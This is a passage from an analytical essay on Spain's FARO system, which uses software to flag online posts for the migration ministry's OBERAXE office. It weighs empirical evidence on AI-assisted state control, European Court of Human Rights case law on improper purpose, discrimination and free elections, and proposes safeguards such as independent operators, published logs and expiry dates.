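The best statistical study of whether AI helps a government keep control is *AI-tocracy* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), which covers facial recognition rather than text classifiers. It combines records of almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database built on news reports.

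The researchers first found that local governments bought more facial recognition for public security in the quarter after unrest. Something else, such as a growing local economy, could have caused both the unrest and the police spending, so they also used changes in the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. People protest less in bad weather, and weather is unlikely to affect police budgets in any other way.

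Weather that favours protest led to a smaller increase in unrest in places that had already bought more of the camera technology. This is indirect evidence that the cameras worked, but it is more convincing than comparing protest numbers before and after a purchase, because protests often fade on their own. Companies that won government contracts also benefited, producing about 49 per cent more software over the next two years, including commercial products.

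The study provides little evidence of how large an effect to expect in Spain. Chinese police can use a protester's face to find and punish them, whereas most people whose posts FARO labels are never contacted. The study measured unrest rather than votes, and Chinese citizens could not vote the government out or challenge it in an independent court. News reports also miss some protests, particularly where officials control the press.

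The method would still work in a democracy. Researchers could check whether ministries buy monitoring tools after criticism rises, and whether criticism later falls more in the areas or subjects the tools cover than in others. FARO alone provides too little data for this, but contracts from many European governments might provide enough.

### Article 18 and hidden purposes

Article 18 of the Convention prohibits governments from misusing their powers by applying restrictions on rights "for any purpose other than those for which they have been prescribed". It applies only together with another right, so an applicant must first show that the state restricted a right such as liberty or freedom of expression.

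The leading case is *Merabishvili v Georgia* (2017). In 2013, the authorities arrested Vano Merabishvili, a former prime minister who had become an opposition leader, on charges that included abuse of power. Seven months later, officials secretly took him from his cell at night to the chief prosecutor, who pressed him for information about another former prime minister's death and a former president's bank accounts.

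The Grand Chamber accepted that a restriction can have several purposes. If one of them is legitimate, Article 18 is violated only when the improper purpose is predominant. The judges also confirmed that applicants can prove an improper purpose with circumstantial evidence. They were not convinced that Georgia had detained Merabishvili mainly to remove him from politics. But they found, by nine votes to eight, that by the time of the night meeting the main purpose had become to get information from him.

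Russian police arrested Alexei Navalny seven times in two years at or near public gatherings. In *Navalnyy v Russia* (2018), the Grand Chamber focused on two of these arrests, for which Russia had shown no legitimate aim. It considered them alongside the other arrests and Russia's increasingly strict laws on protest, and concluded that the real aim was to suppress political pluralism.

*Selahattin Demirtaş v Turkey (No. 2)* (2020) is the closest of the three to an electoral case. Turkey detained Demirtaş, a leader of a pro-Kurdish opposition party, in November 2016. He stayed in detention through a referendum on presidential powers and a presidential election in which he was a candidate. The Grand Chamber found that the predominant purpose of the detention was to stifle pluralism and limit political debate.

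Each of these cases involved a prominent politician, a series of recorded decisions, and officials who knew whom they were detaining. A flagging system has none of these. In FARO, ministers set the general policy, OBERAXE writes the criteria, a company turns them into rules, software labels the posts, staff pick a few, and a platform removes them. Everyone involved can truthfully say they did not set out to silence the opposition, even if most of the posts removed are the opposition's.

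Article 18 is about purpose, so a biased result is not enough to prove a breach. Suppose OBERAXE's records showed that it reported 40 per cent of the opposition supporters' posts in its sample but only 10 per cent of comparable posts by government supporters. A minister's order might explain the difference, but so might the search terms, the training data or the habits of individual reviewers. An applicant would have to show that someone wanted the imbalance, or at least knew of it and kept it because it was useful.

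Governments have an incentive not to test their monitoring systems for political bias, because any bias a ministry finds becomes evidence against it, and if it never tests, it can plead ignorance. The law should therefore require testing.

A case against a group of decision-makers can still succeed. In *Miroslava Todorova v Bulgaria* (2021), the Strasbourg Court found a violation of Article 18 together with Article 10 because the body that disciplines judges had acted mainly to punish the president of a judges' association for her criticism. That body decided collectively, but it had a single target and a file naming her. An applicant against FARO would usually lack such evidence.

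Discrimination may be easier to prove. Article 14 prohibits discrimination, including on grounds of political opinion, in the enjoyment of Convention rights. In *D.H. and Others v the Czech Republic* (2007), which concerned Roma children in special schools, the Grand Chamber accepted statistics as evidence of indirect discrimination without proof of intent. Nobody seems to have used this reasoning against political bias in software, and a government could still try to justify the difference in treatment.

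### Free elections and pluralism

Article 3 of the Convention's first protocol requires states to hold free elections to the legislature under conditions that ensure "the free expression of the opinion of the people". It would cover a Spanish general election, but not a referendum like the one in the Hungarian ballot-app case. In *Demirtaş*, the Strasbourg Court also found a violation of this right, because the detention had kept an elected member out of parliament.

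A government's influence over public debate is much harder to challenge under this article. In *Communist Party of Russia and Others v Russia* (2012), opposition parties and politicians complained that biased television coverage had made the 2003 parliamentary election unfair. The Strasbourg Court took the complaint seriously but found no violation, partly because there was not enough proof that the government had manipulated the coverage. A party that blamed its defeat on a few hundred removed posts would have an even weaker case.

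An applicant can rely on pluralism without proving that the minister had a hidden purpose. When the Strasbourg Court decides whether a restriction was necessary, the public's interest in hearing competing political views counts against the state, especially before a vote. An opposition supporter could argue that OBERAXE's reasons were too weak to justify the removal of a post about government policy during a campaign.

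*Manole and Others v Moldova* (2009) concerned journalists at the state broadcaster, whose news heavily favoured the president and the government. The Court found a violation of Article 10 because the law did not sufficiently protect the broadcaster from political control. A monitoring office that decides which political posts to report could also need legal protection from the ministers whose policies those posts discuss, though the analogy is imperfect because the office does not broadcast anything.

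### The case for acting anyway

Leaving online debate alone also favours some speakers over others. If one side pays for thousands of fake accounts, it gains when the government does nothing, and so do people whose abuse silences migrants. Sánchez argues that hatred on social media is "extremely lucrative for some", and if platforms earn money from the attention it attracts, they have less reason to remove it.

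The Convention allows a democracy to defend itself. In *Refah Partisi v Turkey* (2003), the Grand Chamber upheld the dissolution of a party that had recently led a coalition government, because it considered the party's plans incompatible with democracy. If a state can dissolve a party in an extreme case, it can surely also watch for organised manipulation.

This is a strong argument for monitoring by somebody, but not necessarily by a migration ministry. Constitutional courts dissolved the Turkish party and annulled Romania's 2024 election. Ministers are poorly placed to judge which opinions threaten democracy, because they can easily mistake the prospect of losing the next election for such a threat. They can act faster than a court, which matters when an attack is imminent, but prosecutors and the police can deal with such cases.

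### Making the tool harder to misuse

Several remedies could reduce the advantage of the party in office, and they work best together.

| Remedy | What it would help with most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent operator | Choice of categories, early access to information | Governments may still control appointments and money |
| Cross-party oversight | Biased selection, changes by a successor | Large parties may agree to ignore small ones |
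| Pre-election limits | Removals close to a vote | No protection between elections |
| Published logs | Detecting bias in removal requests | They do not show what the software searched for |
| Expiry dates | A successor's use of the tool | Parliaments may renew the law out of habit |

An independent operator would do the most to stop monitoring from favouring the government in office, because it would take the tool away from the people with a motive to misuse it. Germany's media authorities are a partial model. Spain's 2022 law on equal treatment provides for an independent authority against discrimination, which would be a better body to run FARO than the migration ministry. The authority's leaders should have long, fixed terms that do not end when the government changes.

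A cross-party committee of parliament could inspect the search terms and watched profiles in private. The opposition should chair it, or at least have enough votes to order an audit. In 2024 a House of Commons committee called for an independent review of the British unit, but a review every few years cannot replace regular access.

Spanish election law already contains models for limits before a vote. Once an election has been called, public authorities may not organise or pay for events that advertise their achievements. When a public body runs a survey on voting intentions during this period, competing parties can ask for the results and must receive them within 48 hours. Parliament could similarly give every party access to FARO's unpublished totals at the same time as ministers.

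From the day an election is called, OBERAXE should also freeze its categories and watch list, and stop asking platforms to remove posts that break platform rules but not the law. It could still report threats to the police or prosecutors. To add a search term for a new racist slur, it could ask the Central Electoral Board, which is made up of judges chosen by lot and professors proposed by the parties.

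Published logs are the cheapest remedy and should come first, because without them it is very hard to tell whether the other remedies work. Each entry could give the date, platform, legal category, event label and result, without the author's name. OBERAXE already records much of this. Only auditors and approved researchers should receive the full text, because it could identify the author. Researchers would also need samples of posts that FARO flagged but nobody reported, because they cannot detect bias in the original search from a log of requests.

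An expiry date would force a new majority to defend the tool in public. The law could lapse a year after each general election unless parliament renewed it, and the ministry would have to publish the tool's error rates before parliament voted. The US Congress has repeatedly renewed a surveillance power that was meant to be temporary, so an expiry date alone does not ensure that a power ends. The law could also require a larger majority for renewal, so that the governing parties would need some opposition support to keep the tool.
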